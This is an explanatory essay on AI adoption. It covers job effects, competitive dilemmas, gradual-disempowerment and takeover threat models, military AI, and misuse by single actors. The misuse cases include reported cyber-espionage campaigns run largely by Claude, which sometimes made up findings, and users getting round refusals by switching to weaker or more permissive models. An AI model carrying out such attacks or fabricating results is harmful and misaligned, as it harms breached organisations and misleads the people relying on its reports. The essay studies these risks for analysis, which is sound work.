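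The effect on total unemployment is small. *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* (Atkinson and Yamco, Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, 2026) found a link between AI exposure and falling employment only among younger workers. The US unemployment rate was 4.1% in October 2026.

### Did the employers that adopted AI cut more?

All these studies compare occupations or industries, so they can't show whether the employers that stopped hiring young people were the ones using AI. If adoption caused the decline, adopters should have cut junior staff more than other employers did.

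In Denmark, chatbots had no measurable effect on workers' pay or hours, according to Humlum and Vestergaard's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026). They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including office clerks, software developers and accountants. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, and compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT came out. The data were good enough to rule out an average effect of more than 2%. Early-career employment in exposed occupations had declined, but no more at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots than at those that did not.

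The records end in December 2024, so they don't cover the next two years, when AI agents improved. Kharazian and colleagues matched AI purchases made through the payments company Ramp with employment histories from online professional profiles, covering 21,559 US firms up to February 2026. They counted a firm as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 on AI in each of three consecutive months, and compared it with firms that adopted later. The third of adopters that spent the most per employee had about 10% more staff over the next two years than they would otherwise have had, and 12% more at entry level. Lighter users showed no significant change.

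This is stronger evidence against mass layoffs by adopters than for AI creating jobs. Adopters were already larger and growing faster than other firms, and a firm may buy AI because it is expanding. The gains came mostly from the information sector, and some may have been matched by losses at competitors.

By contrast, another US study, by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, found that firms adopting AI slowed their hiring of junior staff. But it counted firms as adopters if they asked for AI skills in job advertisements, and Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that this reliably shows which firms use chatbots.

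Comparisons between adopters and other firms can also miss losses that AI did cause. An insurer might stop recruiting trainees because it expects to buy a claims system next year. A small broker might lose its customers to an automated competitor. Both would count as non-adopters, and their losses would make the adopters look better. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention these problems as reasons to be careful with such studies. There is strong evidence up to mid-2026 that AI had not caused widespread job loss, and fairly strong evidence that young people were finding it harder to enter occupations exposed to AI, but how much of that difficulty is due to AI is unknown.

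### When an employer's refusal is not enough

Workers can often choose whether to use AI, but that choice does little to protect their jobs. At Danish workplaces that neither encouraged chatbots nor provided them, about 40% of workers had used one for work. Where employers encouraged chatbots, supplied them and trained people to use them, 93% had. Most users (85%) spent the time they saved on other tasks. But employers decide how many people to employ, and refusing to use a chatbot does not protect a clerk whose company buys a system that processes claims without clerks.

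Freelancers have no employer who could refuse to replace them with AI. If a company used to pay a freelance writer for product descriptions and now gets them from a chatbot, the writer loses work although nobody has been dismissed. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Bottom Rung* cites a study of a large freelancing platform, which found that advertisements for writing and coding work fell by 21% relative to manual work within months of ChatGPT's release. Advertisements for illustration and other image work fell by 17% after image generators arrived. Corporate payment records also show that by 2025, most of the companies that had paid freelancers three years earlier no longer used any.

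AI was probably not the only reason these firms stopped using freelancers. But an earlier study by Stevens, described by Kharazian and colleagues, found that the firms that had relied most on freelancers later adopted AI more heavily. For every dollar they cut from freelance spending, they spent about three cents more on AI.

Employees could also lose work because their company's customers adopt AI. If taxpayers start asking a chatbot the questions they used to pay an accountant to answer, an accounting firm has less work for its employees even if it has refused to adopt AI itself. This is still a broad-adoption pathway, because the loss grows with the number of customers who switch, but it depends on the customers' decisions rather than the firm's.

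An employer can also reduce its workforce without dismissing anyone. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, reports that human resources executives see AI's effects more in merged roles and in jobs they avoid filling. If a fifth of a company's clerks leave each year and it replaces none of them, only about half will remain after three years. These cuts don't appear in Challenger's layoff figures, and the people who would have been hired never learn about the jobs. An employer that expects to automate can stop hiring before it has adopted any AI.

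An employer can easily reverse a hiring freeze by advertising the posts again, but the effects are harder to undo for the people it shut out. Meng and Chen point out that entry-level jobs provide training and a route to promotion as well as a wage. A company that stops taking trainees may therefore run short of experienced staff years later, when the people it would have trained have gone into other work.

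### Could job loss become a catastrophe?

Forecasts of AI's effect on jobs differ widely. Humlum and Vestergaard cite a 2025 prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Low unemployment in late 2026 does not refute the prediction, because the period it covers runs until 2030. But even 20% unemployment would be more like a depression than like humans losing control of the world.

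Whittlestone, in *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, argues that job displacement and extreme risks may be more closely related than they seem. The argument builds on *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues. In the past, people whose jobs disappeared could move to other kinds of work. If AI did most cognitive tasks more efficiently than people, it could also do much of the new work, and human labour as a whole would matter less. People would then have less power over the economy, while AI systems controlled more of its resources and made more of its decisions. Eventually, the economy might serve AI's activities so completely that it no longer maintained the infrastructure and supply chains people need to survive.

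Whittlestone acknowledges that this relies on the debatable assumptions that AI will become better than people at most cognitive tasks, that employers will automate a large majority of valuable work, and that people will fail to keep high-level control over the AI systems in the economy. The second is about adoption, and the employment data so far show nothing close to automation on that scale.

If the main danger of job loss is that people lose power, rather than income, a universal basic income would not be enough, because it would give people money but no say in how the economy runs. Whittlestone suggests asking whether people should keep certain jobs, such as those in politics or infrastructure, because they carry power that humanity as a whole needs. Societies might also look for ways to give people power that doesn't depend on their work. Governments could track the danger by measuring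 AI's share of GDP.

In the July 2026 conference talk, Narayanan argued that no milestone a company reaches in the laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. In the worked example, even a model that could do every task would remove only 100,000 of the million jobs if employers adopted it at the same rate and still cut half the hours they saved. Everyone would lose their job at once only if adoption and cuts jumped along with the model's abilities. A model that good would give employers more reason to adopt it, so the shares would not stay fixed, but employers would still need time to reorganise.

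In the talk, Narayanan predicted that future jobs would be radically different and advised people to build skills that complement AI. There is a little evidence of such adaptation in Denmark, where chatbot users were more likely than others to have changed occupation. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for the users who changed than for other employed workers, but too few changed to raise average pay among users.

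Narayanan's argument about speed does not rebut most of Whittlestone's case, because gradual disempowerment does not require a sudden shock. Slow job loss would give governments and voters more time to respond, but they would have to notice it, and a hiring freeze is harder to notice than a mass layoff. The extra time would also help less if employers who wanted to keep their staff could not afford to because their competitors had automated.

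## Can anyone refuse AI while rivals adopt it?

A harm that depends on millions of people choosing AI can be hard to stop even though each of them could refuse, because anyone who refuses alone may lose out. Suppose two rival insurers are each deciding whether to replace their claims clerks with an AI system. The table gives invented figures for their yearly profits.

| | Rival keeps its clerks | Rival adopts AI |
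| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm keeps its clerks | 10 each | 4 for the firm, 12 for the rival |
| Firm adopts AI | 12 for the firm, 4 for the rival | 7 each |

If the rival keeps its clerks, the firm earns 12 by adopting and 10 by abstaining. If the rival adopts, the firm earns 7 by adopting and 4 by abstaining. Adopting is better whatever the rival does, and the rival faces the same choice. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both firms adopt and earn 7 each, although they would have earned 10 each if neither had.

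The result depends on the payoffs. If AI saved so much money that both firms earned 13 by adopting, neither would regret it. Even when the firms lose, their customers may gain from lower prices, as in ordinary competition. The dilemma is a problem for everyone else only if the firms are giving up something that other people value, such as a safety check or human control over a decision.

A regulator can change the outcome by fining adopters. A fine of more than 3 would make abstaining better whatever the rival did. A fine of 2.5 would deter only a firm that expected its rival to abstain too.

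The firms might also restrain each other if they face the same choice every year. Suppose each firm abstains until the other adopts AI, and then adopts it permanently. A firm that adopts first gains 2 in the first year but loses 3 in every later year. Each firm therefore does best to abstain as long as it values each year's profit at least 40% as much as the previous year's. But each firm has to be able to see whether its rivals have adopted AI, which is much harder with two thousand insurers than with two.

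### The gradual disempowerment argument

Some researchers think competitive pressure to adopt AI could eventually cause humanity to lose control over the future. *What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, argues that AI will widen the gap between goals that are easy to measure and people's actual goals. For example, a police force can improve its crime figures by preventing crime or by suppressing complaints. Systems that learn by trial and error will find whatever improves the figures. People would correct the worst cases until the systems became too complex for them to understand. Some states might slow down, but Christiano expected them to fall behind economically and militarily.

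In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano added that people would eventually be unable to reverse the changes, because by then most actors in the world would be AI systems, which would not want to go back.

Andrew Critch, who co-wrote the "production web" story, tells several versions of it in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Companies automate their managers first in one version and their engineers first in another. In a third, regulators demand detailed reports from the automated companies, but some countries relax their rules to attract business, and the stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. All the versions end the same way because competition rewards automation regardless of who automates first.

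Critch compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the rest keep going and that person catches up. It can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat somewhere else than to keep one person away. Similarly, Critch thinks that reforming or closing a single AI company might not work, and might be harder than changing the conditions under which all of them compete.

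In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply these ideas to the economy, culture and the state. They argue that these systems serve people reasonably well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. The systems also can't function without human work and thought, so they have to keep people alive, educated and fairly cooperative. If AI replaced that work, the systems would no longer depend on people, and people's deliberate control over them would weaken. This could happen even if no AI system tried to seize power.

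#### The economy

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% goes to pay for labour. The economy therefore consists largely of people making things for other people, which is why people who lose their jobs to AI could also lose their power over the economy, as Whittlestone warned.

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push firms towards replacing people. A company can copy an AI worker for the price of the computing power, while a human expert needs years of training. Employers also pay taxes and follow safety rules for human staff that don't apply to software. Firms that insist on close human oversight would be slower than firms that don't. People also stop learning skills that they think AI will soon have, which gives employers another reason to automate.

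In the milder outcome, people live comfortably on investments or government payments but no longer decide what the economy is for. In the severe one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. Chin traces a similar path from widespread use of AI to lost jobs and unmet basic needs. Chin concludes that much of the prevention has to come from how society integrates AI and provides for people, because no single system or event causes the harm.

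#### Culture

Until now, ideas have needed people to spread them. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited how harmful it could become. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this limit would no longer apply if AI systems produced, passed on and consumed much of our culture.

People would have good reasons to use AI tutors and companions, which are cheap and endlessly patient. As more conversation and entertainment came to depend on AI, people who avoided it would lose touch with everyone else.

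A small example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, and those posts became training data for later models. Models from other companies could then take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm. It spread partly because it was easy for AI systems to reproduce.

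*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that culture is the hardest of the three systems to defend, because it shapes what people want. Someone whose tastes have gradually changed doesn't feel that they have lost anything, so they have no reason to join a boycott or vote for change. This is plausible but hard to test, since a contented public would look the same whether AI had manipulated it or served it well.

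*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, describes how individual habits could have collective effects. A team that relies heavily on AI might produce work that reflects human values less well than the work of a purely human team. If the AI-reliant team is also faster, it will still win the business.

#### The state

Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army and police. This dependence limits their power, because officials and soldiers can refuse orders and even dictators have to worry about revolt. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could remove these limits by generating tax revenue and doing much of the policing and administration.

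Their precedent is the *rentier state*, a country whose government lives mostly on income such as oil revenue and so depends less on its people. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI, uses the same comparison to argue that governments should pass the tax before they lose their reasons to look after citizens. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Citizens of those two countries are fairly well off but have little say in government, so they are better evidence for the milder outcome, in which people still live comfortably after losing their influence.

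#### Why one system may not rescue another

If AI took away people's wages, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. The companies could also spend their profits on lobbying and advertising to protect their position. A country that gave up AI to avoid this might become poorer and weaker than its rivals, and the most powerful countries would then be those whose citizens had the least power. Kulveit and colleagues support measures such as mandatory human oversight and taxes on AI revenue, but expect these to be mostly stopgaps. They write that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

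### Would people really let this happen?

The researcher Tom Davidson doubts the economic step. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes from August 2025, he argues that people will still own the companies and machines after they stop earning wages. All income goes to human owners if AI systems aren't paid, and governments can tax the AI systems if they are paid. A few people might become extremely powerful, but that is different from everyone losing power. Davidson guesses that total human disempowerment is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, if developers have solved the technical problem of alignment.

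Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They cite the English landed aristocracy, which owned most of the country's wealth before the industrial revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs. Owners also need a state that enforces their property rights. And people can keep a formal title long after they lose control. Britain's tax authority, for example, still collects money in the name of a king who doesn't set the taxes. But English kings lost their powers through civil war and revolution, so this example suggests that disempowerment would involve open conflict rather than a quiet decline.

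Davidson also thinks the people in charge could coordinate. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and their leaders would face the same dilemma repeatedly, which makes restraint easier to sustain, as it was for the two insurers. They could ask truthful AI advisers what would happen if they kept competing. But leaders are less free than this suggests, because a chief executive who gives up profits for the sake of humanity may be replaced by one who won't.

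In Davidson's strongest version of the scenario, about 20 leading developers build models that hundreds of firms adapt. Users come to prefer AI that plays down the danger, and those who insist on the truth become a shrinking minority. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how many parties would have to hold back and whether they would recognise the problem in time. Davidson expects a gradual process to leave time to respond, with help from AI. Christiano expects real disagreement about whether things are going badly, because people will be getting richer for a while.

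Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, adds that wealthy people might be shielded from the harm, so the people best able to act would have the least reason to. Bales aimed only to show that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to study, and deliberately focused on how things could go wrong.

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that these scenarios make the public too passive. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, feedback only makes the problem worse, but in reality people resist. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Opponents of AI have already tried strikes, hunger strikes and sabotage of training data. Jedlička expects serious conflict between people whose income depends on AI and people who have lost theirs to it, and different outcomes in the United States, Europe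 and China.

History is better evidence that people will resist a new technology than that they will succeed. The machine-breakers didn't stop the adoption of mechanical looms, but Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and won limits on the use of AI. They negotiated with the alliance that represents the major studios, so the limits bound competing studios at the same time. A single writer who refused to work with one studio that used AI would have achieved much less.

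### Armies and nuclear weapons

Armies compete without a regulator above them. A military decision system might combine reports from drones and satellites, rank possible targets and recommend a response. A commander can still reject the recommendation. But if the enemy's system can find and attack a target within a minute, a commander who spends ten minutes checking may lose the weapons before using them. So two armies might both give up human checks, even if both would prefer that people check every target.

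*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), by military technology specialist Paul Scharre, argues that military competition over AI does not meet the traditional definition of an arms race but is still dangerous. If many armies adopt AI, wars could become faster and more violent, and leaders might find it harder to limit or end them. States that believe they are in a race might also skip tests and use unsafe systems. An army will rush if it believes its rival is about to gain an advantage, even if that belief is wrong.

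An article in Lawfare argues that AI competition has no finish line. New weapons have usually given a country only a temporary advantage before others copied them, and AI may spread faster still. In the insurers' terms, 12 against 4 soon becomes 7 for each side. This gives governments a reason to agree on limits. But a government that expects a war next month cares a great deal about a temporary advantage, and it can't easily check what software its enemy is running.

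Speed is most dangerous in nuclear command. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that American missiles were approaching. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. An AI system that treated the warning as reliable and recommended an immediate response would have given him less opportunity to make that judgement.

A country also gives up less by refusing AI in nuclear launch decisions than on the battlefield. If its submarines can strike back after an attack, it gains little by letting a machine launch its missiles a few minutes sooner. This may help explain why the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, could agree in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the agreement has no means of verification and covers only the final decision. AI could still interpret the radar data or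 draft the options, and a president with minutes to decide would have little chance to question its work.

### Regulating one industry at a time

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that races to deploy unsafe products are an old problem that varies by industry, and that regulators should handle each industry separately. Where people can trace harm to the company responsible, as they usually can in aviation but not on social media, liability works like the fine on the two insurers. Narayanan and Kapoor also see the rivalry between the United States and China as mostly a race to develop models rather than to deploy them.

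This is a good answer to worries about unsafe cars or medical devices, where one regulator can bind all the competitors in a country. It helps less with armies, which have no shared regulator. It also doesn't fully address gradual disempowerment. A health regulator can check whether an AI system diagnoses patients accurately, and a financial regulator can check whether another lends fairly. Both systems could pass while people lost influence over society as a whole, and neither regulator is responsible for preventing that loss.

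### Adoption that nobody formally decides

The two insurers at least knew they were making a decision. But when a supplier adds AI to software an office already uses and switches it on by default, doing nothing no longer keeps the office from using AI. The office can refuse only if someone notices the feature, finds the setting and turns it off.

Staff can also adopt AI on their own, as many Danish workers did without their employers' encouragement. Workers face a small version of the insurers' dilemma, because someone who drafts reports in half the time may look better than a colleague who waits for permission. An employer can block chatbots on its computers, but it can't easily stop employees from using them on their phones. An employer that doesn't know its staff are using AI can't check their work for the errors AI tends to make.

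Even a deliberate decision to adopt AI can become hard to reverse. Jedlička describes how organisations get locked into a technology through the money they have spent, the routines they have built and the need to work with others who use it. Suppose both insurers have adopted AI and now want their clerks back, and rehiring and retraining would cost each of them 6. If both go back, each insurer's yearly profit rises from 7 to 10, and it recovers the cost in two years. If only one goes back, its yearly profit falls from 7 to 4, and it never recovers the cost.

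American companies may be getting locked in to Chinese AI in this way. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on open-weight models from China. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026), they found that startups and large companies were adopting these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs consider this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years.

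That warning probably applies to some companies more than others. A firm that uses a model for simple tasks may be able to replace it quickly, but one that has retrained a model on its own data and built products around it has much more to redo. Either way, a startup that pays extra for an American model has higher costs than a competitor that doesn't.

The chairs recommend barring the Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Contractors would then no longer be at a disadvantage for refusing the models, because every company bidding for the same contract would have to follow the same rule. The chairs also want the United States to develop its own open models, which could make it easier for everyone else to refuse the Chinese ones.

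### When refusal works

California quickly stopped one use of AI on 11 November 2026, when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). Several cars had entered a stretch of road closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, so California's decision also affected passengers in other states.

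California could enforce this because a company needs the state's permission to run driverless cars on public roads there. The cars are easy to see, and Waymo controls where they all go, so the state had to deal with one company rather than thousands of drivers. A competitor would need permission too, so it couldn't simply take over Waymo's freeway passengers with its own driverless cars.

The state also refused only the use that had gone wrong. A week later, Waymo was still providing more than 500,000 weekly rides on city streets. But even a narrow refusal can do harm. Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles and found 82% fewer injury crashes than with comparable human drivers. If its cars are also safer on freeways, keeping them off for long could lead to more injuries.

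In September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States announced restrictions on students' use of AI. New York City announced a ban on generative AI for students in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (September 2026). A district can enforce such a rule in the classroom, because it chooses the software on school computers and teachers can see what pupils are doing. It also faces little of the competitive pressure that an insurer does, because few families will move to a neighbouring district just because it allows chatbots.

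The districts are also not giving up a well-established benefit. *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (Education Week, November 2026) describes a Stanford review of 1,686 papers, only 52 of which could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI explained things or gave them practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

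The bans are much harder to enforce at home, where pupils have their own phones. Pupils compete for marks, and one who writes an essay unaided may get a lower mark than a classmate who secretly used a chatbot. Teachers can remove that advantage by having pupils write essays in class.

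## How many people must choose to use AI for an attack to happen?

One attacker using AI can be enough to cause a disaster, so a government might still face a disaster even if it kept nine in ten would-be attackers from using AI. By contrast, a school district that keeps nine in ten pupils from using chatbots has prevented most of the harm it was worried about.

### The chance of at least one attack

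Suppose *n* people are able to carry out an attack with AI, and each has a chance *p* of doing so in a given year. Each person's chance of not attacking is 1 − p. If they all decide independently, the chance that nobody attacks is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one attack is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 300 people each have a 1% chance of using AI for an attack, the chance of at least one attack is about 95%. If half of them gave up AI, the chance would still be 78%. By contrast, if half of the employers in an industry gave up AI, the job losses from AI would halve.

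| People able to attack | Chance of an attack if each has a 1% chance | Chance of an attack if each has a 0.01% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 95% | 3% |
| 150 | 78% | 1.5% |
| 69 | 50% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 5% | 0.05% |

Halving the number of people does halve the average number of attacks, from 3 a year to 1.5 in the 1% case. That is a large benefit if each attack is small, as with email fraud, but 1.5 a year is still too many if a single attack would be a catastrophe.

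When attacks are very rare, as in the right-hand column, halving the number of people roughly halves the danger. Few people try to make biological weapons, so keeping dangerous abilities from even some of them could help more than the 1% example suggests.

The formula assumes that people decide independently. Suppose instead that all 300 would attack after the same event, such as someone publishing a way around a model's safeguards, and that this event has a 1% chance of happening. The chance of any attack is then only 1%, but 300 attacks would happen at once.

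It also assumes that everyone is equally likely to attack. If three of the 300 were certain to attack and the rest never would, the average chance of attacking would still be 1%. Taking AI away from a random half of the 300 would leave an 88% chance that at least one of the three still had it. Finding those three and taking AI away from them would prevent every attack.

### When well-meaning people act alone

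The same arithmetic applies to honest mistakes. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group in which everyone wants what is best for the group and any member can do something that affects all the others. If each member relies on their own judgement, somebody will act more often than is good for the group. They call this the *unilateralist's curse*.

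Suppose ten developers have each built a model that would be too dangerous to release as open weights. Each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that a release would do more good than harm. The chance that at least one releases its model is about 65%, although none of them wants to hurt anyone.

*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from a similar problem in auctions, where the winning bidder may have paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less. Likewise, the developer that releases its model is probably the one that most underestimated the danger.

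As a remedy, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose that people give more weight to what the rest of the group thinks. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues instead that acting without wider consent is mostly good. That is easier to accept when an employee exposes a fraud than when a developer releases something nobody can undo. An attacker who wants to cause harm has no reason to consult the group.

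### Cyberattacks in which AI did much of the work

The most detailed accounts of such attacks come from Anthropic, which can see how people use its Claude models. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude's coding agent against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a handful of these organisations.

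Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, decided when to move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, and approved what to steal. At one stage, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step. The operators couldn't simply trust these findings, because Claude sometimes exaggerated them or made them up. For example, it reported login details that didn't work.

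Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers attacks the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table lists four of them.

| Attackers | Targets | What people did | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A group that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe | Chose each target and adjusted the automated system | Stole hundreds of gigabytes of data, including the mailboxes of drone component makers |
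| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for data theft and extortion | Companies including software providers, an airline and an energy firm | Set general goals and demanded money from victims | Took more than a terabyte from one company, and data on about 200 customers of another |
| A Chinese-speaking group, probably based in Changsha, that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Built the system, read its results and took part in some break-ins | Took student data from an education company and citizens' records from a government agency |
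| One French-speaking political activist | 42 organisations, including European political parties, media outlets and think tanks | Directed a set of AI agents | Got into at least 14 and published personal data in searchable form |

The activist's case comes closest to an attack that depends on only one person. The activist stole about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform, some of which included people's political opinions, and then built a service that let anyone search by name for people linked to the targeted movement.

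Anthropic chose these cases because they were unusual, and it sees only what people do with its own models. It thinks such campaigns would have taken many skilled operators a year earlier, but nobody ran the same attacks without AI for comparison. None of the attacks depended on a technique new to defenders. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step. The cases are therefore better evidence that AI makes attacks easier to carry out and more numerous than that it makes each one worse.

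In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied a broader group of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored how concerning each account's use of AI was. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of the rise, and the scores don't measure whether attacks succeeded.

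Most of these people used AI to prepare for attacks. About 69% used it to help develop tools, while only 6.5% used it to move through a network they had already entered. Guru and colleagues also found that an attacker's technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the risk score. If unskilled people can benefit as much from AI as skilled ones, *n* in the formula grows.

### Fewer accomplices, more victims

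Carlini (2025), in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, argues that AI could make attacks much worse without superhuman skill, just by making them cheap. A criminal may need hours or days of research to write a convincing scam email to one person, so criminals save the effort for valuable targets. If AI can do the research for almost nothing, one criminal can write to everybody. The number of victims then depends much less on the number of criminals.

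Large operations have also needed many people, and any of them could refuse to help. Carlini makes this point about government surveillance, where an employee who finds the work wrong can quit or leak it to the press. Suppose a plan needs four helpers, each has an even chance of agreeing, and the planner can't replace anyone who refuses. Only one such plan in 16 would get all four. If AI can do the helpers' work, the planner no longer needs their consent.

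Attackers may not have to buy AI. The French-speaking activist ran the whole campaign for a month on stolen access keys, which let a program use a company's AI account at the company's expense. Some ShinyHunters affiliates did the same with keys they found during break-ins. Broad adoption can make single-actor attacks easier, since every company that connects AI to its systems has keys that someone could steal.

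A single organization can use AI to produce propaganda by itself, but the attack also needs people to read it. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news websites to a French advertising agency, which had used Claude to write and rewrite their articles. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but most of those Anthropic identified drew little visible response from real readers.

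### What a biological attacker still needs

Criminals can steal data using only computers, but a weapon has to work in the physical world. Anthropic describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group test-fired a guided rocket, but the test seems to have failed.

Biological weapons also require materials, equipment and practical skill, and people who will never use the model control access to these. A supplier can refuse to ship DNA, a laboratory manager can refuse to let a stranger in, and a scientist can refuse to train someone. In their reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend strengthening such controls, for example by screening DNA orders better and tracking who has access to dangerous materials. These measures also work against attackers who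 don't use AI.

#### Can AI replace laboratory skill?

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems. But a model that answers an expert's questions well may be unable to teach a beginner to do the work.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helped 153 people with little or no laboratory experience do practical biology. They randomly assigned about half to use only the internet, and the rest to use the internet plus the leading models of the time, with some of the usual safety filters turned off. Participants spent eight weeks in a laboratory, working without guidance on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing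 a harmless virus.

Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells (69% against 55%), but that difference could have been due to chance. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because laboratory technique is easier to copy from a video than from written instructions.

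The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn most beginners into competent virologists within two months, but weaker evidence that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked.

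The participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory and chose their materials from a list, advantages that an attacker might not have. The trial therefore did not measure how hard it is to obtain a laboratory or materials. It also measured averages, whereas an attack by a single actor depends on exceptional people. Nine of the 153 beginners finished the core tasks, and more than half of those nine did so without AI.

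AI helps beginners much more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 10 people with no scientific background on written questions, and 47 people with scientific training outside biology on programming tasks. Beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). The review also cites evidence that current models can accurately guide someone through recreating a live virus from DNA that commercial suppliers make. If so, the supplier's decision whether to fill the order matters even more.

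Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial that compared how well Beam, a newer open-weight model, and Kimi K3, an existing model, helped beginners plan how to recreate a dangerous virus. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory, and the trial was too small to give statistically significant results. Reflection wanted to know whether releasing Beam would add to the danger from models that people could already get. That is a sensible question about one release, but every model in a long series could pass such a test if each were only slightly more dangerous than the last.

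#### People who already have a laboratory

Trained scientists have already overcome most of the obstacles that stop beginners. The review suggests that even people with university-level training in biology may benefit more from AI than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

All five cases of possible biological misuse that Anthropic published in September 2026 involved working scientists. The company doesn't claim they intended harm, and the same research could lead to vaccines or medicines. One researcher was planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Safeguards blocked this work on Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher used weaker ones, which gave mostly clerical help.

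In another case, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists access to Claude in countries where the company doesn't offer it. The operator was back within days. The platform also sent requests that Claude was likely to refuse to more permissive models from other companies. One AI company's refusal is therefore a weak safeguard when another company's model will comply. The funders and institutions that decide whether the experiments go ahead may be better placed to stop them.

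In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a future repeat of the laboratory trial found that AI made beginners five times as successful, an outbreak caused by people would be twice as likely. This is only a judgement, but it makes sense that the risk would grow more slowly than the skill if attackers still needed materials and a motive.

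### When the single actor is a government

Governments have money, skilled staff and their own computers, so they can get past obstacles that would stop most criminals. Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that one government could start a disaster it could not stop. The disaster would come from a *military AI cyber agent*, a program that plans and carries out attacks on computer networks entirely by itself.

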